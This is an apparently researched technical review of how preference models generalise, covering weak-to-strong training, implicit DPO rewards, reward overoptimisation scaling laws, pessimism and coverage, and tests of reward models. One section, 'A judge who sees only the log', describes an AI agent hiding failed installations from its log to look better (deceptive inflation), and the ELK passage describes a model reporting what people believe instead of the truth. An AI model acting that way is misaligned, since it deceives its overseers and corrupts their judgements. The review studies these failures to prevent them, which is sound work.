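| | Anthropic Helpful | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| | UltraFeedback | 0.2 | 4.7 |

ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. It still left the Qwen student worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data, and changing the strength of the limit or the layer it applied to did not fix this. Simpler limits on training, such as stopping early, gave part of the benefit.

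On unfamiliar datasets, students with ordinary training fell 6.4 points short of the accuracy achievable with correct labels, and weak labels accounted for only 1.2 of those points. The other 5.2 would have remained even if every label in the original dataset had been correct, and ANCHOR removed almost none of them. The datasets differ in subject, style and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues did not arrange them by the quality of their responses. Their results therefore show that a change of source is a serious obstacle even with a perfect judge, but not how the models would perform on better responses from the same source.

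### Why language models make poor scorers of their own

A policy trained with DPO can also score a response by how much more likely training has made it. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared these implicit scores with those of ordinary preference models trained on the same comparisons. The two were equally accurate on new examples from the same source. On data from other sources, the ordinary model was more accurate over 90% of the time. The implicit scores were 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at worst.

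Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, so having to learn both cannot explain why these models do poorly. The researchers trained language models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, but could not produce any correct routes.

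The main weakness of implicit scores is that they depend on a response's exact words. An ordinary preference model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one usually raises the score of the other. An implicit score is computed from the probabilities of individual words, and the probabilities of all the words that could appear at a given position must add up to 1. Making one word more likely therefore takes probability away from the alternatives, including its synonyms. As a result, training can lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one.

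To show this, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. When they paraphrased the responses, the ordinary models still got every pair right, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing. The differences were smaller with real preference data. The table gives average accuracy after training on UltraFeedback.

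| Test data | Ordinary preference model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit models did better on unfamiliar subjects, for reasons Razin and colleagues leave open, so neither kind of model is always the safer choice. But excellent responses will often have the same strengths as earlier ones in wording the model hasn't seen, and implicit scores are least reliable when the wording is new.

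### Quality and the appearance of quality

So far, a correct label has existed for every response, even if the model never saw it. Now suppose a judge compares research reports and cares a lot about whether their sources are real. The weak reports contain clumsily invented sources, such as articles in journals that don't exist, and the judge catches every one. A preference model trained on these comparisons could learn to reward real sources or sources that this judge would believe are real. More generally, it could learn to reward quality or whatever looks good to the judge.

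The argument that comparisons cannot decide between these two has three steps:

1. In every training comparison, the response that looks better to the judge is the better one.
2. Both scorings therefore rank every training pair the same way, and both are compatible with the comparisons.
3. A more capable writer can invent a source that the judge cannot tell from a real one, and the two scorings then disagree.

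Collecting more reports of the same kind doesn't help, since the two scorings agree on those as well. High accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't help either, because the same judge labelled them. Something other than the comparisons therefore has to determine which scoring a preference model learns, though the model could still learn the right one.

Work on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021, makes the same distinction for a model that answers questions. The model may have information about a situation that people cannot see, and its developers want it to report that information. They can train it only on questions whose answers they can check. After that training, the model might report the information it has, or it might predict what a person would believe and report that instead. The two methods give the same answers whenever the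 person is right. They give different answers when, for example, someone has tampered with a security camera and the model has detected the tampering but the person watching the screen has not.

### A judge who sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preference learning with a judge who sees only observations, such as a log of what a program did, instead of everything that happened. The judge forms a belief about what probably happened and calculates the expected return under that belief. The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected returns as the scores. A developer who assumes the judge saw everything will learn how good each outcome looks to the judge instead of how good it is.

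In one example, an AI agent has to install software on a user's computer. The installation may fail, and the agent can add a command that keeps any error message out of the log. If the log contains nothing about the software, the judge doesn't know whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it.

Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 4, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and no attempt 0. Let p be the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows nothing.

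| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the judge | The same, if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0 | 2 − 2p | 1.8 |
| Does not try | 0 | −4p | −0.4 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better to any judge whose suspicion of a hidden failure is below 50%. A judge who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, because an empty log from an agent that always attempts the task can only mean a hidden failure. Real judges rarely know this much about a policy that is still changing.

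Lang and colleagues prove that this is part of a general pattern. Suppose that events fully determine what the judge sees, that some policy looks best but isn't, and that the truly best policy doesn't look best. Then the policy that looks best must have at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes the judge overestimate it more, as hiding errors does. The other is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that the judge underestimates it less. For example, an agent might fill the log with details that the user doesn't want, just to prove that it did the work.

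Better coverage doesn't solve this problem. The guarantee that Skalse and colleagues proved for unlimited noisy comparisons assumes a judge who sees each trajectory in full. Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons, including some with hidden failures, but the wrong policy still scores highest.

A developer who knows exactly what the judge would believe about every log could try to correct for the judge's limited view. The comparisons then determine the true returns up to a constant, plus any change that averages out to zero under the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. In some tasks there is none, and small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. In other tasks the ambiguity can be ruinous. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command,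 and the judge thinks the agent used the command in 10% of successes. Adding 90 to the value of those successes and subtracting 10 from the others leaves the average unchanged, so the judge would make the same choices. But a policy trained on the altered values would always use the hiding command.

In four small tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. The tests also gave the learner the judge's exact beliefs, which nobody could write down for a real person reading a long report.

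### Whether a pretrained model would learn quality anyway

Many researchers expect training to favour quality over what looks good to the judge, even though the comparisons don't. A pretrained language model already has some idea of what makes code work or a claim true. To predict what looks good to a particular judge, it would also need to know everything that judge misses. Quality would then be the simpler concept and easier to learn. Burns and colleagues hope for something similar, arguing that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out that knowledge. The simplicity argument requires only that training tends to find simpler hypotheses, not that they are more likely to be true, which Manski would dispute.

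Ten easy examples can't teach a model university science, so the transfer from easy to hard questions that Hase and colleagues found must come largely from pretraining. They suggest that language models may represent the truth of easy and hard statements in much the same way. Student models that surpass their weak supervisors have learned something other than the supervisors' mistakes. In tests by Le and colleagues, keeping a preference model close to its pretrained representations usually improved its performance on unfamiliar data.

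However, most of this evidence involves mistakes that a student would find hard to copy. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes the point precisely for regression, where a model predicts a number. It proves that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is how far the student's predictions end up from the teacher's labels. A student that cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes has a large misfit and is certain to improve on the teacher. If it can reproduce them perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem promises no improvement at all.

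Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be much easier for a strong model to copy than those of a small language model. A strong model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and probably represents human opinions well, including wrong ones, but it may not readily represent what a GPT-2-level model would output. They also note that the pretraining text included people's correct answers to tasks like the ones they tested. No such answers exist for work that nobody has yet done or understood, so a model's knowledge about it may be harder to elicit. Their students also did worst on preference modelling, the task most relevant here.

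The reply also assumes that quality and appearance fit the comparisons equally well. But if the judge makes mistakes within the training range, appearance fits better. Suppose a judge's blind spots cause 20 wrong choices in 1,000 comparisons. A model that scores appearance could predict all 1,000 choices. A model that scores quality has to treat the 20 as random errors, which gives it a total loss of about 140 bits. In an exact trade-off between fit and simplicity, quality would have to be simpler than appearance by that amount to make up the difference. With 100,000 comparisons and the same error rate, it would have to be simpler by about 14,000 bits. Real training doesn't make this exact trade-off, and stopping it early can keep a model from learning rare mistakes, but more data from the same judge still strengthens the case for appearance over quality.

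How far the reply can be trusted therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. A model gains little by learning mistakes that are rare and follow no pattern, but regular mistakes may take very few bits to describe. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to favor responses with broken web links, and a preference model can learn to reward links without checking where they lead.

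## How far optimisation can go on a fixed set of comparisons

A preference model's scores always contain some error because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons, even if every comparison is judged correctly. Across random responses, positive and negative errors roughly balance. Among the highest-scoring responses, positive errors are more common, because a response can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Any method that searches for high scores therefore selects for positive errors as well as quality.

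### Selecting for errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. If a response scores s above the average, its quality is above average by an expected

s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and the error in the score have equal variance, on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Keeping the best of 16 responses then raises the score by 2.5 standard deviations of quality and the quality itself by 1.25. Selecting from more responses always raises the expected quality further.

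Since quality often does fall in practice, this model leaves something out. One likely omission is that errors are larger where comparisons are scarce. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 99% of responses are familiar, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are unfamiliar and just as good on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3.

| Responses kept | Share that are unfamiliar | Average quality |
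|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 0 |
| Those scoring above 2 | 7% | 1.85 |
| Those scoring above 4 | 86% | 0.96 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 halves the average quality, because most of the responses that pass are unfamiliar ones that the preference model scored too high by chance. This is overoptimisation, and it can happen without bad judgements or trickery by the policy. Gao and colleagues suspect that the falls they observed had a similar cause. They give the example of a preference model that keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

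### Two preference models from one dataset

In 2022, Bai and colleagues detected the problem without a gold score. They split their comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy to raise the first model's score and used the second only to check the same responses. The two models' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. Some of the policy's apparent progress therefore came from errors specific to one half of the data. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

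Disagreement between the two models reveals a problem, but they can also agree when both are wrong. Both learned from the same crowdworkers' choices between responses from the same sources, so they might overrate the same kind of fluent wrong answer. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this, and believe the divergence came from a lack of data at high scores.

Crowdworkers also compared versions of a policy from different points in its training. The policy improved, but by much less than the preference model had predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the preference model had scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers talked to the policies from the start. Another possible cause is that score gaps don't always add up. If judges' choices imply that A is 2 points better than B and B is 2 points better than C, their choices between A and C may imply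 a gap smaller than 4.

To fill the gap in the data, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons and retrained their models each week. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. The new responses filled in the sparse upper end of the score range. In the controlled test that favoured mixed data, the mix consisted of about 15,000 early comparisons, 15,000 between responses picked by best-of-N sampling, and 15,000 from trained policies. The losing policy's preference model had learned from 44,000 early comparisons, so the gain came from which responses were compared rather than the number of comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the final policy's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues doubt that this represents performance on real tasks.

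### How the gold score rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter preference model, whose score they called the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained smaller preference models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each small model, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

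The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fit the results:

best-of-N: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the preference model. Roughly, α sets how quickly optimisation raises the gold score, and β sets how quickly the preference model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance.

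Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so the gain peaks at 1.25 at a divergence of 6.25, when N is about 1,400. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion responses per request. It is hard to over-optimise this far with best-of-N sampling, but reinforcement learning can keep moving a policy for as long as training continues. Reinforcement learning also uses much more KL divergence for the same change in the gold score, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe divergence for the other.

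Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as preference models grew. More data also helped, but its effect on α and β had no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training on four times as many raised it substantially.

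Penalising the policy for KL divergence had no measurable benefit. At any given divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. They also define the gold score as correct, so their results exclude harm from judges' mistakes.

Training without a separate preference model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using DPO and two similar methods. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As KL divergence increased, quality again rose and then fell, and the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted well. Policies allowed to move far from the reference were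 often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised soonest, and smaller models relied more on length.

Rafailov and colleagues explain how this can happen with a small example. A request has three possible responses, and the data contain two judgements, one for the first response over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference policy gives all three the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A policy that gives those two 50% each therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and puts the remaining 99% on the third response, which nobody has judged.

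### Repeating the collection

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate what new comparisons are worth. If a developer covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new preference model for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, a second stage adds 0.69βd, and a fourth adds only 0.29βd. New comparisons reduce the losses described by β, but not the ordinary shrinkage in the first example, where only half of the gain in score is real.

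Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested collecting new preferences in each of four rounds, on 1,000 requests per round. They used small models, a policy with 410 million parameters and a gold model with 7 billion. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but with most methods the gains faded after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

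Once no judge can reliably compare the improved responses, the developer has to work with a fixed set of comparisons.

### A ceiling on the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much improvement a fixed set of comparisons can support, however cleverly a developer uses it. Their model has these parts:

- There is a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
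- A request makes some of these responses suitable. Each response is suitable with probability p.
- Judges make M comparisons between pairs that the developer chose without knowing the rewards.
- The original policy picks a suitable response without any knowledge of the rewards. The trained policy may use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the original can be at most K.

The gain is the trained policy's average reward minus the original policy's. Aouad and colleagues prove that

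gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof consists of two separate limits, and the lower one applies.

The first limit comes from K. Under the original policy, the reward R of the chosen response is normally distributed around a mean μ, so for any positive number t the average of e^(t(R − μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2). A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e raised to that quantity. Applied to t(R − μ), it gives

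t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that minimises the right side shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). This explains why improvement starts out proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues found.

The number of comparisons, M, sets the second limit. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and every other response has an expected reward of μ, whatever the judges chose. So the trained policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable response that appears in a comparison. On average there are at most 2pM of these, and the best of that many normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. The added 1 allows for requests where every compared response is below average and the policy does better to pick another.

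This second limit would apply even if the developer knew the exact reward of every compared response. Noisy judges can make the result worse. The table shows the limit when K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if every response suits every request (p = 1) | Ceiling if one in 100 does (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 2.5σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ |
| 300 million | 6.4σ | 5.6σ |

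About one response in 20,000 is at least 3.9σ above the mean, so even 1,000 comparisons could in principle support a large improvement. But when p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons a thousandfold, from 300,000 to 300 million, raises the ceiling by only 1.2σ.

To show that a logarithmic limit is the right kind, Aouad and colleagues describe a method that comes reasonably close to it. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and has judges compare every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer can completely rank 774 responses. The best response is on average about 3.2σ above the mean, against a ceiling of 5.2σ, if p is 1, K is not a constraint, and the judges make no mistakes. With Bradley–Terry judges, the gain still grows at the same rate.

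Using earlier results to choose each new comparison would do better. If judges compare each new response with the best one so far, 300,000 comparisons are enough to find the best of 300,001 responses, which is about 4.6σ above the mean. This method falls outside the theorem, which assumes the pairs are fixed in advance.

The theorem limits how much quality can rise, but doesn't predict that it will fall. In this model, a developer who used the comparisons perfectly would give every uncompared response the average score, so optimisation would not push the policy towards any of them. A neural network instead gives each uncompared response its own score, and optimisation can select for the errors in those scores. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller K leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one mostly adds risk.

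### Testing the ceiling with a 70-billion-parameter judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a design like Gao's. The gold score came from a preference model with 70 billion parameters, and the models under test had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 requests, giving 300 separate pairs per request and 300,000 comparisons in total. The researchers trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding requests to increase the number. They tested each preference model on 128 new requests with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N sampling reached for any N.

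If the theory is right, this peak should be linear in √(log M). The table shows the fraction of the variation in the peaks that lines in √(log M), log M, √M and M each explained. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Preference model | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
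| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish much less clearly between log M and √(log M), because the two are almost linearly related over this range of M. The two forms are nearly tied for the smallest model, but √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger models with noiseless labels. Replacing best-of-N with a method that gives higher-scoring responses more weight, as ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would, gave almost the same fits. Noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, made the fits slightly worse.

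The fits support the shape of the curve but not the height of the ceiling, because each line had its own free starting point and slope. The value of p for real requests is also unknown. Under the model's assumptions, the first limit already capped the gain at 4.0σ, because the best of 8,192 responses has a KL divergence of only 8.0. All the responses came from one language model, so the experiment measured how well a preference model picks out that language model's best responses. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human judges and trained policies to future work.

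### When unseen responses can be told apart

The ceiling depends on the assumption that the rewards of different responses are independent, which rules out extrapolation to better behaviour. Under this assumption, we learn nothing about any other clear explanation from seeing one beat a muddled one. All uncompared responses look the same, so a policy can't expect to do better than the best response in the comparisons.

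The experiment shows that this isn't literally true of language models. The preference models picked out good responses to the 128 test requests, even though no comparison had included a response to any of those requests. The theory uses p to represent this ability, as though the same response could suit many requests. A real preference model instead detects features that different responses share.

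Linear scores are at the opposite extreme, because every comparison helps determine weights that apply to every response. The cone rule relied on this to settle comparisons far outside the training range. Suppose there are ten independent, normally distributed features, σ is one point of Bradley–Terry score, and judges make 1,000 comparisons between random responses. The estimated scores of new responses would typically correlate at about 0.99 with the true ones, and picking the highest-scoring of a million new responses would give an average gain of about 4.8σ. With independent rewards, 1,000 comparisons can never support an average gain of more than 3.9σ.

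Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what can be learned about one response from another. With linear scores, more comparisons bring the correlation closer to 1, and the gain can keep growing with the number of new responses to choose from. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues found does not apply, as long as the score stays linear even for extreme features. With independent rewards, each comparison gives information only about the responses in it, so the ceiling is unavoidable.

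Real responses lie between these extremes. Correct spelling probably has about the same value in any letter, but the value of an original argument may depend on details not found in any earlier argument. A developer who expects to exceed the ceiling is therefore assuming that the preference model extrapolates correctly beyond its training comparisons.

### A best-fitting scorer that keeps failing

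A set of comparisons can be inadequate even when the score is linear in the features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four actions in which the usual training method can fail however much data it has. We can treat the actions as responses and name the two features that matter: an invented source, which lowers the true score by 1, and a summary, which raises it by 0.1.

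| Response | Invented source | Summary | True score | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 | All comparisons but one |
| 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 | All comparisons |
| 3 | No | No | 0 | One comparison |
| 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 | No comparison |

Judges compare responses 1 and 2 many times, which eventually determines the value of a summary very precisely. But they compare responses 2 and 3 only once, and that judgement is the only evidence about invented sources. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the judge prefers response 2. If so, the best-fitting weights reward invented sources, and a policy that maximises the score picks response 1 or 2, losing at least 1 point compared with response 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons. As the number grows, it approaches 0.27.

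The failure persists because all the new comparisons are of the same pair. If even one in a hundred were between responses 2 and 3, the error would eventually disappear. In real datasets, nearly all the comparisons can similarly involve common differences such as length and tone, with only a handful covering rare but important ones.

Pessimism avoids the failure. The developer considers all the weights that fit the data acceptably, not just the best-fitting ones, finds each policy's lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Suppose the acceptable weights for an invented source run from −2 to 2, because a single judgement barely constrains them, and those for a summary run from 0.05 to 0.15. Relative to response 3, the lowest possible values are −1.95 for response 1, −2 for response 2 and 0.05 for response 4. The developer therefore picks response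 4, the best response and the only one no judge saw. With fewer comparisons, the range for a summary might include negative values. The developer would then pick response 3, which is only 0.1 worse than response 4.

### Coverage

Pessimism succeeded here because the comparisons covered the one difference that mattered. Coverage describes how well comparisons constrain the score differences that matter for the policy to be chosen. For linear scores, Zhu and colleagues measure it as a distance from a reference response. When each comparison changes only one feature, as in the example, the squared distance is the sum over features of

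(difference from the reference)² / (average squared difference among the comparisons)

A short distance means good coverage. For example, with 10,000 comparisons and response 3 as the reference, response 4 has a distance of almost exactly 1, because it differs from response 3 only by a summary, which varies in 9,999 of the comparisons. Response 1 also has an invented source, which varies in only one comparison, so its distance is about 100.

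The lowest value of a policy is then its estimated lead over the reference minus

f × distance

where f sets how far the acceptable weights can be from the best-fitting ones. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. For response 4, the deduction shrinks to nothing. For response 1, the distance grows as fast as f shrinks, so the deduction stays large however many summaries the judges compare.

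Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times f times the distance of the best policy. Only the best policy needs good coverage, because pessimism gives bad policies low values even when the comparisons cover them poorly. If the best policy has poor coverage, the theorem still guarantees that the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any other policy that the comparisons cover well.

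The theorem assumes linear scores with known features. For nonlinear scores, Zhu and colleagues prove an error bound with a part that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open whether it can be removed. A neural network also has far too many acceptable settings of its weights to check. Developers therefore use approximations, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence penalty is one of them. This penalty is crude because it discourages movement away from the reference policy in every direction, including those that the comparisons cover well.

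### What pessimism costs far from the data

A developer who wants behaviour far better than any in the comparisons needs a policy that moves far from them, and pessimism then needs many more comparisons to guarantee the same bound on the loss. If the best response differs from the reference in a familiar direction but by ten times as much, its distance is ten times as great, and so is the bound. Returning the bound to its original size takes 100 times as many comparisons.

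Pessimism loses more when the best response does something new. Suppose one response improves on the reference in familiar ways worth 2 points. Another makes the same improvements and also checks its claims against the original data, which no compared response did. The checking is worth 3 points, but the developer knows only that its value is between −5 and 5. The lowest possible value is about 2 for the first response and −3 for the second, so pessimism selects the first and loses 3 points. More comparisons wouldn't change this unless some included such checks. If the new feature had been harmful, with a value of −3, the same rule would have saved 3 points, and the developer can't tell from the comparisons which case applies.

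How cautious a pessimistic method is also depends on its assumptions. In the earlier example, an explanation's value peaked at 2.5 at five pages, but judges had compared only explanations of up to two pages, where the value reached 1.6. The table shows what a pessimistic developer would do when choosing among explanations of up to twelve pages, even if they knew the exact value of every length up to two pages.

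| Assumption about each further page | Lowest value at twelve pages | Pessimistic choice | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the value by at most 1, up or down | −8.4 | Two pages | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Adds between 0.6 and 1, as before | 7.6 | Twelve pages | −2.4 | 4.9 |

Under the first assumption, pessimistic optimisation stays within the training range and misses the better explanations just beyond it. Under the second, even the lowest score keeps rising with length, so pessimistic optimisation fails in the same way as optimising an ordinary preference model that extends the trend. Considering the worst case doesn't help if the set of scorings excludes the true one.

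A developer who can still get reliable judgements doesn't have to accept these losses. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking judges about the pairs whose differences the existing comparisons cover worst. In the four-response example, those pairs differ by an invented source. With 25 comparisons between responses 2 and 3, the chance that most of the judgements favour the wrong response would fall from 27% to below 1%. Another million comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would leave that chance unchanged.

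## Tests and safeguards for a particular preference model

Developers usually test a preference model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons. A model that fails this test should not be trusted. Developers also need further tests, because a model can pass this one and still misjudge behaviour that is better than any in its training comparisons.

### What held-out accuracy misses

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether more accurate preference models are better for training policies. It studied generative reward models, which read two responses and write down which is better instead of scoring each one. The task was writing short stories. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes, served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of stories to train smaller judges. Each small judge then trained a policy by repeatedly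 choosing between two of the policy's new stories.

The researchers saved one small judge at several points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained the better policy. They also compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answers at once reached a higher peak rating.

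These results depend on a gold judge that is itself a learned model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy opened with the same line. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from policies trained with answer-at-once judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The study is therefore better evidence that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts training success than that either kind of judge leads to better stories.

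Accuracy on familiar test data can also favour the wrong type of model. *GRAM* (2025) reports that ordinary preference models did better than generative ones on familiar test data but worse on unfamiliar data.

One reason for the mismatch is that some errors matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses a common form of reinforcement learning, which mainly reinforces responses that score above the policy's current average and that the policy already writes fairly often. A high score for a bad response is harmful, and even a middling score can be harmful if the policy often writes that response, because training may get stuck on it. A wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the average or if the policy almost never writes the response.

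Some scoring errors help training. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre but more common one was worth 0.8, and all others were worth −1. With correct scores, the policy settled on the mediocre response for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

They used this analysis to design an accuracy measure that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm. In tests with 13 preference models and four language models, it usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

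The reassuring result about rare responses also holds only for a limited length of training, because the proof requires their initial probability to be exponentially small in that length. If a preference model overrates a kind of response that the policy is initially very unlikely to produce, the error may have no effect early in training but cause serious damage later.

In one *RMGAP* test, a preference model picks the best of four responses to a request. The responses differ in style, and only one suits the request. For example, one request asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation to give teenagers. The best result is 49.27%, about twice what guessing would achieve. This test is closer to best-of-N sampling than a pairwise comparison is.

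The benchmark also rewords each request twice and checks whether the ranking stays the same. The model with the 49.27% result kept its ranking only 16.34% of the time, while another model that picked the best response almost as often (49.16%) kept its ranking 57.95% of the time. A developer can run this check without labels, even on responses that nobody can judge. The developer learns much only from a failure, though, because a model that always preferred the longest response would pass every time. *RMGAP* also doesn't test whether a better result leads to a better policy.

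### Hiding the best behaviour

A truncation test measures extrapolation directly, by hiding good behaviour that judges can still assess:

1. Choose a cutoff in quality and remove every comparison that includes a response above it.
2. Train a preference model on the remaining comparisons.
3. Use the model to order pairs of the hidden responses, and check its answers against the judges' choices.
4. Lower the cutoff, repeat the test, and plot the error against the gap between the cutoff and the hidden responses.

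Good responses are hard to rank even without extrapolation, so the developer should also train a second model on the same number of comparisons from the full range. The difference between the two models' errors is the error due to extrapolation. The plots of predicted against true scores for T-REX were a simple test of this kind, with a single cutoff.

Pretraining can make this test too easy because the language model's pretraining data already includes many excellent essays. A good result may therefore not carry over to kinds of essays that nobody has written yet.

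The test needs behaviour at several levels of quality. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues generate this for control tasks by starting with a policy that imitates the rejected behaviour and improving it step by step towards the preferred behaviour. They then check whether a reward model ranks the policies in that order. The method assumes that the preferred behaviour comes from an optimal expert, so it can test a reward model only up to that expert's level.

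Success across one gap supports trust across a larger one only if the same features determine quality there. Suppose the quality of an essay is the sum of its clarity and its originality, which vary independently and follow normal distributions. A preference model has learned to score only clarity. Its accuracy then depends on how much each feature varies among the essays:

accuracy = 1 − arctan(spread of originality / spread of clarity) / 180°

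| Essays | Spread of clarity | Spread of originality | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training range | 1.0 | 0.10 | 97% |
| Slightly better | 0.9 | 0.15 | 95% |
| The best that judges can assess | 0.8 | 0.20 | 92% |
| Better still | 0.2 | 0.80 | 58% |

A developer who plotted the first three results would expect about 90% for the next group. But the model does little better than chance there, because nearly all the essays are clear and they differ mainly in originality. Developers can look for such a change by asking judges for their reasons. If judges praise clarity in weak essays and originality in the best ones they can assess, the curve is a poor guide to results on better essays.

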